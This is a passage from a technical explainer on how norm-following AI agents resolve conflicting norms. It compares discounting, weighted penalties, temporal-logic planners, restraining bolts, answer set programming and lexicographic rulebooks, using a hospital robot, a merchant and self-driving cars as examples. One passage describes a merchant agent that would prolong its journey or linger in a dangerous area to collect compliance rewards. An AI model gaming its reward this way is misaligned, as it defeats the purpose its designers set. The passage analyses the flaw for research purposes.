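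The expected count already allows for the chance that a later violation never happens, so that chance is not a reason to discount. Suppose there is a 40% chance that, if the agent delays, the person in the corridor will step aside and make the violation unnecessary. Delaying then has an expected count of 0.6 and acting now has a count of 1, so the agent will delay without any discounting.

A discount factor of 1 doesn't work for a task that never ends. The total number of violations is infinite whether a robot breaks a norm once an hour or once a year, so the totals can't show which robot is better. The hospital can divide the work into shifts and count the violations in each one, but then the robot has no reason to avoid violations after the shift ends. If it finishes a shift parked in front of the fire exit, only the steps it spent there before the end count as violations. The hospital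 can prevent this by ending the shift only when the robot is back in its charging bay.

### What the hospital robot does

At the junction, reversing violates H (do not touch a person), crossing violates P (do not enter the ward) and N (make no noise), and waiting violates B (do not block the fire exit) for three steps. We assume that crossing takes one step, like reversing.

| Action | Norm value, γ = 0.9 | Norm value, γ = 1 | Violations now | Task reward |
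|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | −1 | −1 | 1 | 5 |
| Cross | −1 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Wait | −2.71 | −3 | 1 | 1 |

The robot first rules out waiting, which has the lowest norm value because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Reversing and crossing tie, but reversing involves fewer violations, so the robot reverses and brushes against the person. An agent that adds up its violations makes the same choice, with totals of 1 for reversing, 2 for crossing and 3 for waiting.

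The filter's fallback also led the robot to reverse, but only because the task reward broke a tie between reversing and waiting. A norm-guided robot reverses here whatever the task rewards are.

The wording of the norms also matters less than it did, though it can still change the outcome. Suppose the hospital rewrites its norms in the same ways as before, by splitting H in two or merging P and N into one:

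| How the hospital writes its norms | Reverse violates | Cross violates | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original four norms | 1 | 2 | Reverse |
| H as two norms | 2 | 2 | Reverse, because of its task reward |
| P and N as one norm | 1 | 1 | Reverse, because of its task reward |
| Both changes | 2 | 1 | Cross |

The robot never waits, because waiting takes three non-compliant steps no matter how the hospital words its norms. But with the filter's fallback, splitting H was enough to make the robot wait.

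Whether the robot should reverse is a separate question. It touches someone rather than block the exit because the touch is over sooner, but a patient with a fresh wound may not agree that a shorter violation is a smaller one. The method does not account for her view, since it treats a moment of contact as equal to a moment of blocking the exit.

### Breaking a norm now to avoid breaking it later

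The merchant wasn't in a deadlock when it entered the second of the four dangerous areas, because it could have gone round. So the method can make the agent break a norm that it could have obeyed at that moment, as well as choose between violations that the agent can't avoid.

One objection is that breaking a norm now is still a violation, even if it prevents later ones. The merchant's norm forbids being in a dangerous area, with no exception for a merchant who does so to avoid two others. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick drew a similar distinction about rights. People can treat rights as a goal and try to keep the total number of violations low, or treat them as "side constraints" on what anyone may do, whatever the total.

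The objection is stronger when different people suffer the violations. Suppose a robot can push past one patient now, or wait and probably brush against two others later. If it minimises violations, it will push past the first patient. She can reasonably complain that the presence of two other people further along did not make her less entitled to be left alone. The contact with her is also certain, whereas the later contacts are an estimate that may be wrong.

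A defender of minimising can reply that a merchant that obeys the norm now will break it twice later. In many of the philosophers' examples, a person has to do wrong to stop others from doing wrong, and can refuse because the others are responsible for what they do. The merchant can't refuse on those grounds, since all the violations are its own. If it matters that the merchant stays out of dangerous areas, it is strange to prefer the route that takes it through more of them.

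This reply seems right for norms that limit a total, such as the total noise on a ward at night. One short beep is better than three, whenever they happen. The reply is less convincing for norms that protect individuals.

A designer who accepts the objection can still have the agent plan ahead by swapping the first two steps of its choice. The agent first keeps the actions with the fewest violations now, then picks those with the highest norm value, and breaks ties by task value.

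| Situation | Norm value first | Fewest violations now first |
|---|---|---|
| The car at the last junction | Takes the other road | Takes the other road |
| The merchant under attack | Negotiates | Negotiates |
| The robot at the hospital junction | Reverses | Reverses |
| The merchant at the second of four areas | Enters it | Goes round it and crosses two more |

The two orders differ only in the last case. In the first case, both turns comply with every norm, so the norm value determines the car's choice under either order.

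Putting a filter in front of a norm-guided agent has the same effect as the swap. The filter lets through only the actions with the fewest violations, and the agent chooses among them by its learned values. This combination did best in the miniature Pac-Man game. But the agent's plan will be accurate only if it learns its norm values with the filter on. Otherwise it may choose a route that depends on breaking a norm later, which the filter will then block.

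The swap can lead to more violations. Suppose a robot can clear a corridor by beeping once, which violates a norm. If it stays silent, it will later meet someone where a trolley blocks its way back and the ward door is locked, so it will have to stand in front of the fire exit for three steps, violating a norm at each one. With the swapped order, the robot stays silent because that violates no norm now, and it ends up committing three violations instead of one.

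If the hospital lets its robot break norms to prevent later breaches, it will also have to explain this to people who see only the first violation. Neufeld suggests running the supervisor again whenever the agent is about to commit a violation, to report the norms and the available actions in that state. For the merchant, this report would show that a compliant path was open, but it wouldn't include the two dangerous areas further along that path. The designer would have to add the norm values of both paths, and preferably the violations the agent predicts on each.

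## Can weights say how much worse one violation is than another?

An agent that adds up its violations treats a knock against a patient and a short noise as equally bad. A designer who disagrees can give each norm a weight, which is a number for how bad it is to violate that norm, and have the agent minimise the weighted total. Suppose the hospital chooses these weights:

- H (do not touch a person): 10
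- P (do not enter the ward): 3
- B (do not block the fire exit): 2
- N (make no noise): 1

One touch is then as bad as blocking the exit for five steps or making ten noises. Somebody has to choose these numbers, and the robot will also apply them in situations that nobody considered when choosing them.

### Plans that give up the least important rules

Robot planners have the same problem as deontic filters. If a planner can't satisfy all its instructions, it normally reports failure. In *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013) give the example of a car that meets a parked car in its lane. Staying in lane matters less than avoiding a collision, so the car should briefly leave its lane to pass.

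Their planner takes instructions written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds words like "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Norm P becomes "always not in the ward". Each formula has a reward, and the planner looks for the path that satisfies the formulas with the highest total reward. Trying every set of formulas would take a long time, so the researchers designed an algorithm that finds the best path in a single search.

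If the hospital used its weights as rewards, a path that satisfied all four norms would earn 16. At the junction, reversing would lose 10 of that reward, crossing would lose 4 and waiting would lose 2, so the robot would wait.

Waiting loses so little because a path either satisfies "always: exit clear" or doesn't. Blocking the exit for an hour loses 2, the same as blocking it for three steps, so once the robot has blocked the exit, it has no reason to move on. The planner also assumes that every action has a single, certain result, which is unrealistic in a corridor full of people.

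### Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner

Kasenberg and Scheutz dealt with both problems. Their planner charges for every step of a violation, and it works in a labelled MDP, where actions can have several possible results. It goes through these stages:

1. The designer writes each norm as an LTL formula and gives it a weight.
2. Software turns each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that keeps track of whether the agent is obeying the norm. The automaton for norm P stays in an "intact" state until the robot enters the ward. It then moves to a "broken" state and never leaves it.
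3. At every step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also chooses whether to keep or suspend each norm. If it keeps a norm, the automaton reads the facts as usual. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays where it is, as if the step had not happened, and the agent pays the norm's weight.
4. The planner combines the MDP with all the automata into one larger MDP. A state in this MDP records the agent's situation and the state of every automaton.
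5. The planner finds groups of states in which the agent can stay forever while satisfying the norms, apart from the steps it suspends. It works out the cheapest way to behave within each group and the cheapest way to reach one.

The resulting policy minimises the expected discounted cost of suspension:

cost(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ × (total weight of the norms suspended in step t) ]

If the planner could not suspend norms, it could only look for the policy most likely to satisfy all of them. When no policy can satisfy them all, this probability is 0 for every policy, and the planner has no basis for choosing one.

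The agent plans before it acts, but chance events may not turn out as it expected. After each step, it therefore reviews its history to find, among the sets of past suspensions that fit what happened, the one with the lowest total weight. It then continues the plan from there.

### The robot and the broken glass

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the planner on their vacuum-cleaning robot in a simulated home with two rooms. The robot has a limited battery. A human moves to the other room with a probability of 12.5% at each step and often leaves a mess. The robot has up to four norms:

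| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not get damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure humans or let them be injured | 40,000 |
| Do not talk to a human who is speaking | 5 |

The discount factor was 0.99. In the simplest of the four scenarios, the robot had only the cleaning norm. It couldn't always obey this norm, because the human kept making messes and the battery ran down. The robot cleaned for as long as it could and then suspended the norm while it recharged, because a flat battery would have forced it to suspend the norm forever.

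In another scenario, the robot faced a puddle that would damage it but would dry up in three steps. The penalty was 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701 for waiting and 200 for vacuuming up the puddle. The robot waited, and if the human made a mess in the other room, it cleaned that up in the meantime.

Next, the researchers put broken glass on the floor and gave the robot no way to warn the human. Leaving the glass for even one step carried a penalty of 1 for the dirty room and 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,000 for the risk of injury. The penalty for vacuuming it up was 200, so the robot vacuumed it up despite the damage.

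In the last scenario, the robot could warn the human, who was on the phone. It needed one step to reach them, and there was an 80% chance they would still be talking. Interrupting had an expected penalty of 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. Leaving the glass on the floor forever had a penalty of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 103.96 was less than 200, so the robot interrupted the call and left the glass where it was.

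These choices all seem sensible, but the researchers picked weights so far apart that most of the comparisons weren't close. The last one was closer, and its result depends on the discount factor. With a factor of 0.995 instead of 0.99, the penalty for leaving the glass forever is 200 and the total is about 204. The robot would then vacuum up the glass and damage itself, even though the norms and their weights are the same.

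The time and memory the planner needs grow exponentially with the number of norms. With four norms, the robot has 2⁴ = 16 ways to keep or suspend them at each step, and with 20 it has more than a million. The planner also has to know the probability of every result of every action. The researchers could supply the 12.5% figure because they had written the simulation, but a hospital doesn't have such figures for its visitors.

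### What the weights do at the hospital junction

The hospital robot can avoid most of these difficulties at the junction, where it has four norms and three actions. As before, we assume that reversing and crossing take one step each and waiting takes three.

| Action | Cost, γ = 1 | Cost, γ = 0.9 | Cost, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cross | 3 + 1 = 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 5.42 | 3.5 |

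Without discounting, the robot crosses the ward. With a low enough discount factor it waits, because the second and third steps of blocking the exit then count for little. The two actions cost the same when

2 + 2γ + 2γ² = 4, so γ² + γ = 1 and γ ≈ 0.618.

Few designers would choose a discount factor that low, but a small change in the weights brings the turning point into the usual range. If B has a weight of 1.4 instead of 2, the discounted total for waiting is about 3.8 with γ = 0.9, so the robot waits, and about 4.2 with γ = 0.99, so it crosses. A designer who picked 0.9 to help the robot learn its deliveries would also have unintentionally decided how it treats the ward.

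The result also depends on how long each violation lasts. If crossing the ward took two steps, the penalty would be 8 and the robot would wait. If the hospital thinks entering the ward is bad mainly because it disturbs people once, however long the robot stays, the norm should apply to the moment of entry. For the fire exit, a penalty that grows with time makes more sense, since the chance that a fire breaks out while the exit is blocked also grows with time. The weight should be set per second rather than per step, so that the total penalty doesn't change when a programmer makes the steps shorter.

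With weights, the robot's choice no longer has to depend on how the hospital words its norms. If the hospital splits H into two norms, it can give each a weight of 5. If it merges P and N, it can give the new norm a weight of 4, and the total penalty for crossing stays the same. But somebody has to adjust the weights each time the norms change, for example when a new department adds its own norm about contact with patients.

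The hospital doesn't need very precise numbers either. Multiplying all four weights by the same positive number doesn't change what the robot does. The robot avoids touching people as long as H is above 4, so H could be 5 or 5,000. But the choice between crossing and waiting is more sensitive to the weights. Without discounting, it changes when the weight of B falls below 4/3.

### Penalties in the agent's reward

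An agent that doesn't know the probabilities can still learn from weighted penalties. One way to do this is with a restraining bolt, named after the devices that keep droids obedient in *Star Wars*. The original version gives the agent an extra reward when it satisfies an LTL formula. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan found that using this reward for norms causes problems.

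Most norms are conditional, and an agent satisfies the formula for "if you are at a tree, do not cut wood" whenever it isn't at a tree. It therefore earns the reward for compliance at almost every step, and can earn more by making the journey last longer. In their example, the merchant in the forest earns 50 points for each item it collects and 100 for each it delivers. The reward for compliance has to be above 103 to make the merchant leave the wood alone, but no such reward works, because above 60 the merchant does better by staying in a dangerous area and collecting rewards for not cutting wood.

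Normative restraining bolts instead penalize the agent for each violation. When an automaton detects a violation, the agent loses points and the automaton resets so that it can detect the next one. A permission works as a reward that cancels the penalty. For example, the merchant loses 100 points for cutting wood but gets them back if it wasn't carrying any.

The researchers gave the merchant a penalty of 5 for being in a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over its goods when bandits attacked it there. As it had with the supervisor, the merchant gave up its goods in the area it had to cross and went round the next one. Without the reset, it would have walked into the second area too, since it would have had nothing more to lose.

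The penalties in a restraining bolt measure what it takes to change the agent's behaviour, which can be quite different from how bad a violation is. These penalties therefore don't show that keeping the goods is 24 times as bad as entering a dangerous area. The researchers found the numbers by trial and error, and the larger one has to outweigh what the goods are worth to the merchant. In 2025, Neufeld et al. calculated the smallest penalties that would enforce the same two norms and got 2.9 and 67.7. Their method can also start from a ranking of the norms by importance. When they ranked reaching the market before sunset above staying out of danger, the more important norm got a penalty of 15.5 and the less important one 57.5.

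This is because the agent adds its penalties to its task reward. At the hospital junction, with no discounting, the totals are:

| Action | Task reward | With the original weights | With all weights divided by five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 5 | 5 − 10 = −5 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Cross | 3 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 3 − 0.8 = 2.2 |
| Wait | 1 | 1 − 6 = −5 | 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 |

In Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner, dividing all the weights by five makes no difference. With a restraining bolt, the same change leads the robot to touch the person, because the reward for the delivery now exceeds the penalty for contact. Keeping the weights and multiplying the delivery rewards by five would have the same effect. A designer who wants the weights to express only how bad violations are should keep them separate from the task reward, as norm-guided learning does.

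### Weights in a logic program

Weights can also go directly into a filter's reasoning. In answer set programming (ASP), a programmer describes a problem as a set of logical rules, and a solver program finds the consistent solutions. A weak constraint is a condition that a solution may break, but with a penalty. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) uses such constraints to express obligations.

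Each weak constraint has a weight and a level. The solver first minimises the total weight of the broken constraints on the highest level, then on the next level down, and so on. Constraints on different levels are therefore ranked, and weights add up only within a level.

Hatschka and colleagues describe a case in which a designer would want the weights of violations to add up. Suppose one obligation matters more than any one of three others, but no more than all three together. The designer puts all four on the same level and gives the three lesser obligations a weight of 1 each and the greater one a weight of 3. The solver will then break one or two of the lesser obligations to fulfil the greater one, but it will treat breaking all three as equal to breaking the greater one.

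The researchers used their program to filter Pac-Man's moves. A similar filter that evaluated only the current step at the hospital junction would calculate penalties of 10, 4 and 2 and make the robot wait. The programmer would have to include the next two steps in the problem description to get the penalty of 6 for waiting.

### When the agent doesn't know which norms apply

So far, the agent has known which violations each action involves or at least how likely they are, but often it knows neither. In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) propose a logic for such cases that separates what is true from what the agent believes ("doxastic" means "to do with belief").

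In their example, an emergency vehicle comes up behind a self-driving car. The car's obligation to move right and let it pass has a weight of 1, and its obligation not to move right if a cyclist is there has a weight of 2. The car can't tell whether a cyclist is there.

| Decision | Cost if there is no cyclist | Cost if there is a cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0 | 2 |
| Do not move right | 1 | 1 |

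The car compares the worst cases that fit its beliefs, 2 and 1, and doesn't move. If there is no cyclist, staying still is the wrong decision given the facts, though the best one given what the car believed.

An agent that minimized the expected weight of its violations, as Kasenberg and Scheutz's does, would move right if it thought the chance of a cyclist was below 50%. Engesser and Ciabattoni reject averaging over the possible situations because the situations may not be equally likely. That is a good reason when nobody knows the probabilities. But if the car has good evidence that the chance of a cyclist is one in a thousand, planning for the worst case makes it hold up an ambulance to avoid a very small risk. Changing the weights wouldn't help much, because any weight above 1 for the cyclist norm leads to the same decision.

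The designer can instead write the norms in terms of the car's beliefs: "do not move right if you can't rule out a cyclist" and "move right if you believe an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist". These two norms never apply together, so the car no longer needs weights to choose between them. If all the norms have this form and the car's beliefs are true, the best decision given its beliefs is also the best given the facts. A program can then quickly turn the choice into weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard optimisation problem with good solvers.

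### Many small violations against one grave one

When an agent adds up weights, enough small violations will outweigh any grave one. Suppose the ward door at the hospital junction is locked, so the robot can only wait for a person to pass or reverse and brush against them. Each step of waiting adds a penalty of 2. If the person takes four steps to pass, the total is 8, which is less than the penalty for brushing against them, so the robot waits. If they walk slowly and need six, the total is 12, which is more than that penalty, so the robot reverses.

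Discounting puts a limit on this. If an agent violates a norm of weight w at every step forever, the total penalty is w / (1 − γ). For the vacuum robot's cleaning norm, that total was 100, far below the 40,000 for an injury, so no amount of dirt could have justified hurting someone. But this protection depended as much on the discount factor as on the weights. With a discount factor of 0.99999, the total penalty for a room that stays dirty forever is 100,000, and the robot would let a person be injured to avoid that penalty.

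The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's best-known example, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), is about this kind of sum. Jones, a technician, is trapped under equipment in a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Most people think we should rescue him at once, however many viewers there are. No viewer's complaint comes close to his, and adding up their complaints doesn't produce a person who suffers more than he does. On this view, the patient whom the robot touches can object that the blocked exit harmed no one nearly as much.

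People who think it is a merit of weights that they add up can point to risk. A robot that moves through a hospital always has some chance of bumping into someone. With the hospital's weights, a 1% chance of touching a person carries an expected penalty of 0.1, so the robot accepts that chance to avoid making a noise, which carries a penalty of 1. If no number of deliveries and quiet nights could justify a small risk of contact, the hospital couldn't use the robot at all.

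Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, conclude from results in Pac-Man that a large improvement on a less important norm can be worth a slight loss on a more important one. The more important norm required Pac-Man to eat a ghost early in the game, and the other forbade it to eat orange ghosts. Giving the first norm a much greater weight made Pac-Man obey it only slightly more often and break the second far more often.

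The objection is strongest when the grave harm is certain and falls on a particular person, like Jones. The Pac-Man result is about how often violations happen over many games, where a small loss means a slightly higher risk. A designer can accept both points. Some philosophers hold that many small harms can together outweigh a somewhat larger one, but never a far more serious one. In answer set programming, the hospital could express this by putting P, B and N on one level and H on a higher one. The robot would then trade noise against blocked exits but would never touch someone to avoid either. Risk would still be a problem, because even a tiny chance of contact would outweigh any amount of noise.

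### Where the numbers could come from

The hospital could ask its staff how long the robot should block the exit before they would rather it brushed against someone, which is a question a nurse can answer. If the answer is five steps, the weight of H should be five times that of B. If the fire officer says two steps and the nurse says a hundred, they disagree about something the hospital needs to settle anyway. If someone says that no length of time would be enough, no weight expresses their view.

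The agent could also observe what people do. Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner needs its norms and weights in advance, but they suggest combining it with methods that learn norms from spoken instructions or from other agents' behaviour. However, people's choices reveal less about weights than about norms. If porters regularly go through the ward to avoid blocking the exit for three steps, this suggests that P and N together weigh less than three times B. Many sets of weights fit that condition, and the porters may just be in a hurry.

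A program can search for the penalties to give a learning agent. In the 2026 experiments, Neufeld and colleagues first decided to score each trained agent by adding its task score to its compliance with each norm, all as shares of the maximum. They multiplied compliance by 10 for a lesser norm and by 100 for a greater one. A program then tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000 and kept the one with the best score. In that combination, the penalty for eating a ghost was 1,637, although Pac-Man earned only 200 points for eating one.

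The designers still have to choose the numbers 10 and 100, but these are easier to discuss than penalties because they refer to how often the finished agent breaks each norm. The search takes a lot of computing time, since each combination required training five agents. The longest runs took about five hours per agent on a single processor core, so a full search could take around 2,500 hours.

Even then, the penalties suit only the learning method the program found them for. In one test, one norm required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points, and a less important norm forbade eating ghosts. With the penalties the program found, agents trained with one standard algorithm failed to eat a ghost in time in about 4% of games, while agents trained with another algorithm failed in about 41%.

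Violations can also make each other worse. If we add the weights of P and N, we assume that a noise in the ward is no worse than a noise in the corridor, which is clearly false if patients are asleep in the ward. The hospital can add a norm against making noise in the ward, but it has to think of the combination in advance. If this norm has a weight of 3, the weights of the norms that crossing violates add up to 7 instead of 4, and the robot waits.

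Before arguing about exact weights, the hospital could therefore list the situations its robot is likely to meet and check which of the robot's choices depend on those weights. At the junction, the staff need to discuss whether blocking the exit for three steps is worse than driving noisily through the ward, but they don't need to agree on whether touching a person should count as 10 or 1,000.

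## Can norms be ranked so that the higher one always prevails?

If a nurse thinks that avoiding time in front of a fire exit, however long, could never justify bumping into a patient, the hospital needs a ranking instead of weights. In a strict ranking, a lower norm matters only when choosing between actions that are equal on every higher norm. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic ordering because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

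The superiority relation of defeasible logic also ranks norms, but it applies only to rules that contradict each other. A lexicographic ordering ranks actions by their violations, so it also works for practical conflicts like the one at the hospital junction.

### Choosing an action norm by norm

Let the norms be numbered from 1, the most important, to m. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each of them. Qᵢ(s, a) is minus the expected number of future violations of norm i, so 0 is the best possible value. The agent then chooses an action as follows:

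1. It keeps the actions with the highest Q₁.
2. Among these, it keeps the actions with the highest Q₂, and it continues in this way down to norm m.
3. Among the actions that are left, it takes the one with the highest task value.

Each step keeps the best of the remaining actions, so the agent always has at least one left, even in a deadlock.

Q-learning needs one change, because the higher norms also limit the agent's later choices. When the agent updates Qᵢ, it must take the maximum over only those actions in the next state that remain after applying norms 1 to i − 1. Without this restriction, a robot driving towards the junction would predict no violations of B (do not block the fire exit), because it could always reverse into the person instead. If H (do not touch a person) ranks higher, the robot will never reverse, so this prediction would be wrong and the robot would have no reason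 to avoid the junction to keep the exit clear.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) describes this rule and traces the version with exact comparisons to a 1998 algorithm by Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári. The paper's own version treats nearly equal values as equal.

### The hospital robot waits

Suppose the hospital ranks its norms H > P > B > N, where P forbids entering the ward and N forbids noise. The robot first compares its actions on H. Reversing violates H once and the other actions don't violate it, so the robot drops reversing. Crossing violates P once and waiting doesn't, so it drops crossing. Only waiting is left, so B, N and the task reward don't affect the choice.

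The weights of 10, 3, 2 and 1 put the norms in the same order, but the robot crossed the ward when it used them. With the ranking, B can't outweigh P however the hospital measures it, so the robot's choice also doesn't depend on the discount factor or the length of a step.

Four norms have 24 possible rankings. The robot always picks the action whose most important violation ranks lowest, which gives these results:

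| Position of the norms | Number of rankings | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| B is below H and below at least one of P and N | 10 | Wait |
| H is below B and below at least one of P and N | 10 | Reverse |
| P and N are both below H and B | 4 | Cross |

The staff therefore don't have to agree on the whole ranking. If they agree that blocking the exit is less serious than either touching someone or entering the ward, the robot will wait.

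### A thousand steps in front of the exit

Now suppose the person stops to talk and the robot would have to wait a thousand steps. Waiting still violates neither H nor P, so the comparison is unchanged and the robot waits. If each step lasts five seconds, it blocks the fire exit for almost an hour and a half.

Some people will see this as the purpose of a ranking. In Scanlon's example, a ranking gives the answer most people want, however many viewers there are. The hospital also doesn't have to invent numbers. A nurse can read the list and predict what the robot will do at the junction, and adjusting the rewards for deliveries can't accidentally change that behaviour.

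One objection is that blocking an exit for that long endangers everyone in the building, while brushing against a sleeve hurts nobody. The philosopher John Rawls gave basic liberties this kind of priority over economic gains in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but he conceded that such an ordering can't in general be strictly correct.

Part of the trouble is that H covers both a brushed sleeve and a broken arm. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019), which presents ranked rules developed for nuTonomy's self-driving cars, recommends measuring how badly an action violates a rule. Its rule against hitting people measures the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so a car that can't avoid a collision will at least slow down. This improves choices between two collisions, but avoiding even a very gentle touch still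 takes priority over keeping an exit clear, however long the exit would be blocked. The hospital could instead split its norms by severity and rank them in this order: "do not injure anyone", "do not block the exit for more than a minute", "do not touch anyone". But the more finely it splits them, the more its ranking resembles the table of exchange rates that the hospital had hoped to avoid.

A second objection is that when chance is involved, the top norm almost always decides alone and the others have no effect. Suppose the person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of brushing against the robot at each step, whether it is waiting or crossing. Waiting for three steps then has an expected 0.0003 violations of H, and crossing for one step has 0.0001. The robot therefore rejects waiting on H alone and drives noisily through the ward. Its original choice depended on waiting and crossing being exactly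 equal on H, and such ties almost never happen under risk.

Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about ranked rules for driving in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*. If one path has violations of 3.005 and 100 on the two highest rules and another has 3.006 and 2, a strict ranking prefers the first because its violation of the top rule is 0.001 smaller, even though its violation of the second rule is 98 larger.

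This seems to me the wrong result for almost any pair of norms, whereas the thousand-step case is one on which reasonable people differ.

### Where the task reward belongs

Neufeld's norm-guided agent also uses a lexicographic ordering, but it puts all the norms in a single rank above the task reward. This ordering doesn't determine which norm matters more in a deadlock, and the agent reverses at the junction.

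A designer who ranks the norms individually also has to decide where the task reward goes:

| Ranking | Choice at the junction |
|---|---|
| H > P > B > N > task reward | Wait |
| All norms together > task reward | Reverse |
| H > task reward > P > B > N | Cross |
| Task reward > all norms | Reverse |

The task reward can be ranked above some norms. If it comes last, the robot may never leave its charging bay, as with norm-guided learning. In an example from Halder and colleagues, a car has to pass a broken-down vehicle. They rank making progress above staying in lane, since otherwise the car would stay behind the obstacle. But the task then takes absolute priority over the norms below it. If deliveries rank above N, the robot will make any amount of noise to save a second.

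### Norms that nobody can put in order

The hospital may be sure that H comes first and N last, but unable to say whether P or B matters more. Censi and colleagues propose a format called a rulebook that allows for this. A rulebook is a set of rules with a partial order, which means that some pairs of rules may be unranked. Each rule gives every possible outcome a number, with 0 for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations.

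Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. If, for any two rules, one ranks above the other, this is the ordinary lexicographic ordering.

Censi and colleagues illustrate a partial ranking with a car that has an obstacle ahead and four possible paths, a to d. The most important rule is to avoid getting stuck, and the least important is to take a short path. Staying in lane and keeping clear of the obstacle come in between, with no ranking between them.

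| Path | Gets stuck | Leaves the lane | Passes too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| d (longer than c) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All the other paths are better than a, and c is better than d because it is shorter. But b can't be compared with c or d. If the designer ranks staying in lane above clearance, the car takes b, and with the opposite ranking it takes c. When the researchers ran both rankings on the planner of their test car, a Renault Zoe, the car likewise either squeezed past a stationary vehicle within its lane or crossed the lane boundary to keep its distance, depending on the ranking.

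Leaving P and B unranked has a similar effect at the hospital junction. Crossing and waiting are both better than reversing, because neither violates H. But crossing is worse on P, waiting is worse on B, and they don't differ on any higher norm.

Crossing and waiting can't be compared, which is different from being equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly better way of crossing would beat waiting. Suppose the robot can cross silently. That is better than crossing with a noise, but it still can't be compared with waiting. A robot that may switch between plans that can't be compared could go from silent crossing to waiting, and then from waiting to noisy crossing. Neither switch is to a worse plan, but the robot ends up with a worse plan than the one it started with.

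Censi and colleagues regard the gaps in the order as an advantage, since they leave engineers free to choose details that nobody else cares about. That is reasonable for a car's exact position in its lane, but less so for the ward and the fire exit, because somebody cares about each. If the robot falls back on its task reward, it crosses because crossing earns 3 and waiting earns 1, so the reward for delivery again determines which norm it violates. To avoid this, somebody has to fill the gap. Developers at nuTonomy added priorities until the order was complete.

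Rules in a rulebook may also have equal rank. One outcome is better on two equally ranked rules only if it is better on at least one and no worse on the other, so equal rank doesn't by itself make violating one rule as bad as violating the other. If each outcome is better on a different rule, the designer has to merge the rules into one to compare the outcomes, for example with a weighted sum. In a third driving test, the researchers merged a rule against changing lanes close to a junction with a rule against sharp turns, and the car's path changed with the weight they gave to turning.

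This mixture suits the hospital well. The hospital could keep H on top and merge P and B with weights of 3 and 2. Crossing then has a penalty of 3 and waiting has a penalty of 6, so the robot crosses. If the person needs only one step to pass, the penalty for waiting is 2 and the robot waits. A thousand steps in front of the exit would now count for more than a moment in the ward, but still for less than a touch.

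New norms are easiest to add at the bottom of the ranking. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a rule below all the others never reverses an existing preference in the rulebook, and neither does ranking two unranked rules or merging two equal ones in a suitable way. A new rule higher up can overturn choices that people had already accepted. This matters because many rules remained to be added. In 2019 nuTonomy's software had about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues expected a full set of driving rules for Massachusetts or Singapore to contain about 200, in about a dozen ranked groups.

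Censi and colleagues' most troubling test shows how much depends on who writes the ranking. They made two vehicles suddenly appear to the planner about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's lane and one in the opposite lane, and limited the brakes so that the car couldn't avoid a crash. With a single rule against collisions, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down. They then gave avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault priority over avoiding collisions caused by others. The car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving against the traffic, so it wasn't to blame, but it crashed at a higher speed. They conclude that engineers shouldn't set priorities about safety and liability, which need national or global regulation after a public debate.

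### When weights give the same result as a ranking

Most planning and learning software minimises a single number, so designers often try to imitate a ranking by giving the norms very unequal weights. In a finite MDP this always works if the weights are far enough apart.

Take two norms with weights w₁ for the higher and w₂ for the lower, and compare policies from the same starting state. Let D be the largest difference between any two policies in their expected violations of the lower norm. Let δ be the smallest difference, other than zero, in their expected violations of the higher norm. If policy x is better than policy y on the higher norm, this saves it at least w₁ × δ. Being worse on the lower norm costs it at most w₂ × D. So x always has the lower total if

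w₁ × δ > w₂ × D, or w₁ / w₂ > D / δ.

If two policies are equal on the higher norm, the choice between them depends on the lower norm, as it should. δ can't be zero, because a finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic policies, meaning policies that always take the same action in the same state. Policies that act at random don't need separate treatment, since none has a lower weighted total than the best deterministic policy.

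With more than two norms, the smallest saving on each norm has to exceed the largest possible loss on all the lower norms together. At the junction without discounting, the robot violates each norm at most once, except for B, which it can violate three times. The smallest difference is 1 for every norm. Starting from the bottom:

- N gets a weight of 1.
- B must be above 1, so it gets 2.
- P must be above 3 × 2 + 1 = 7, so it gets 8.
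- H must be above 8 + 7 = 15, so it gets 16.

The totals are now 16 for reversing, 9 for crossing and 6 for waiting, so the robot waits, as it does with the ranking. If the wait could last a thousand steps, P would need a weight of at least 2,002 and H at least 4,004. With those minimum weights, the totals would be 4,004 for reversing, 2,003 for crossing and 2,000 for waiting.

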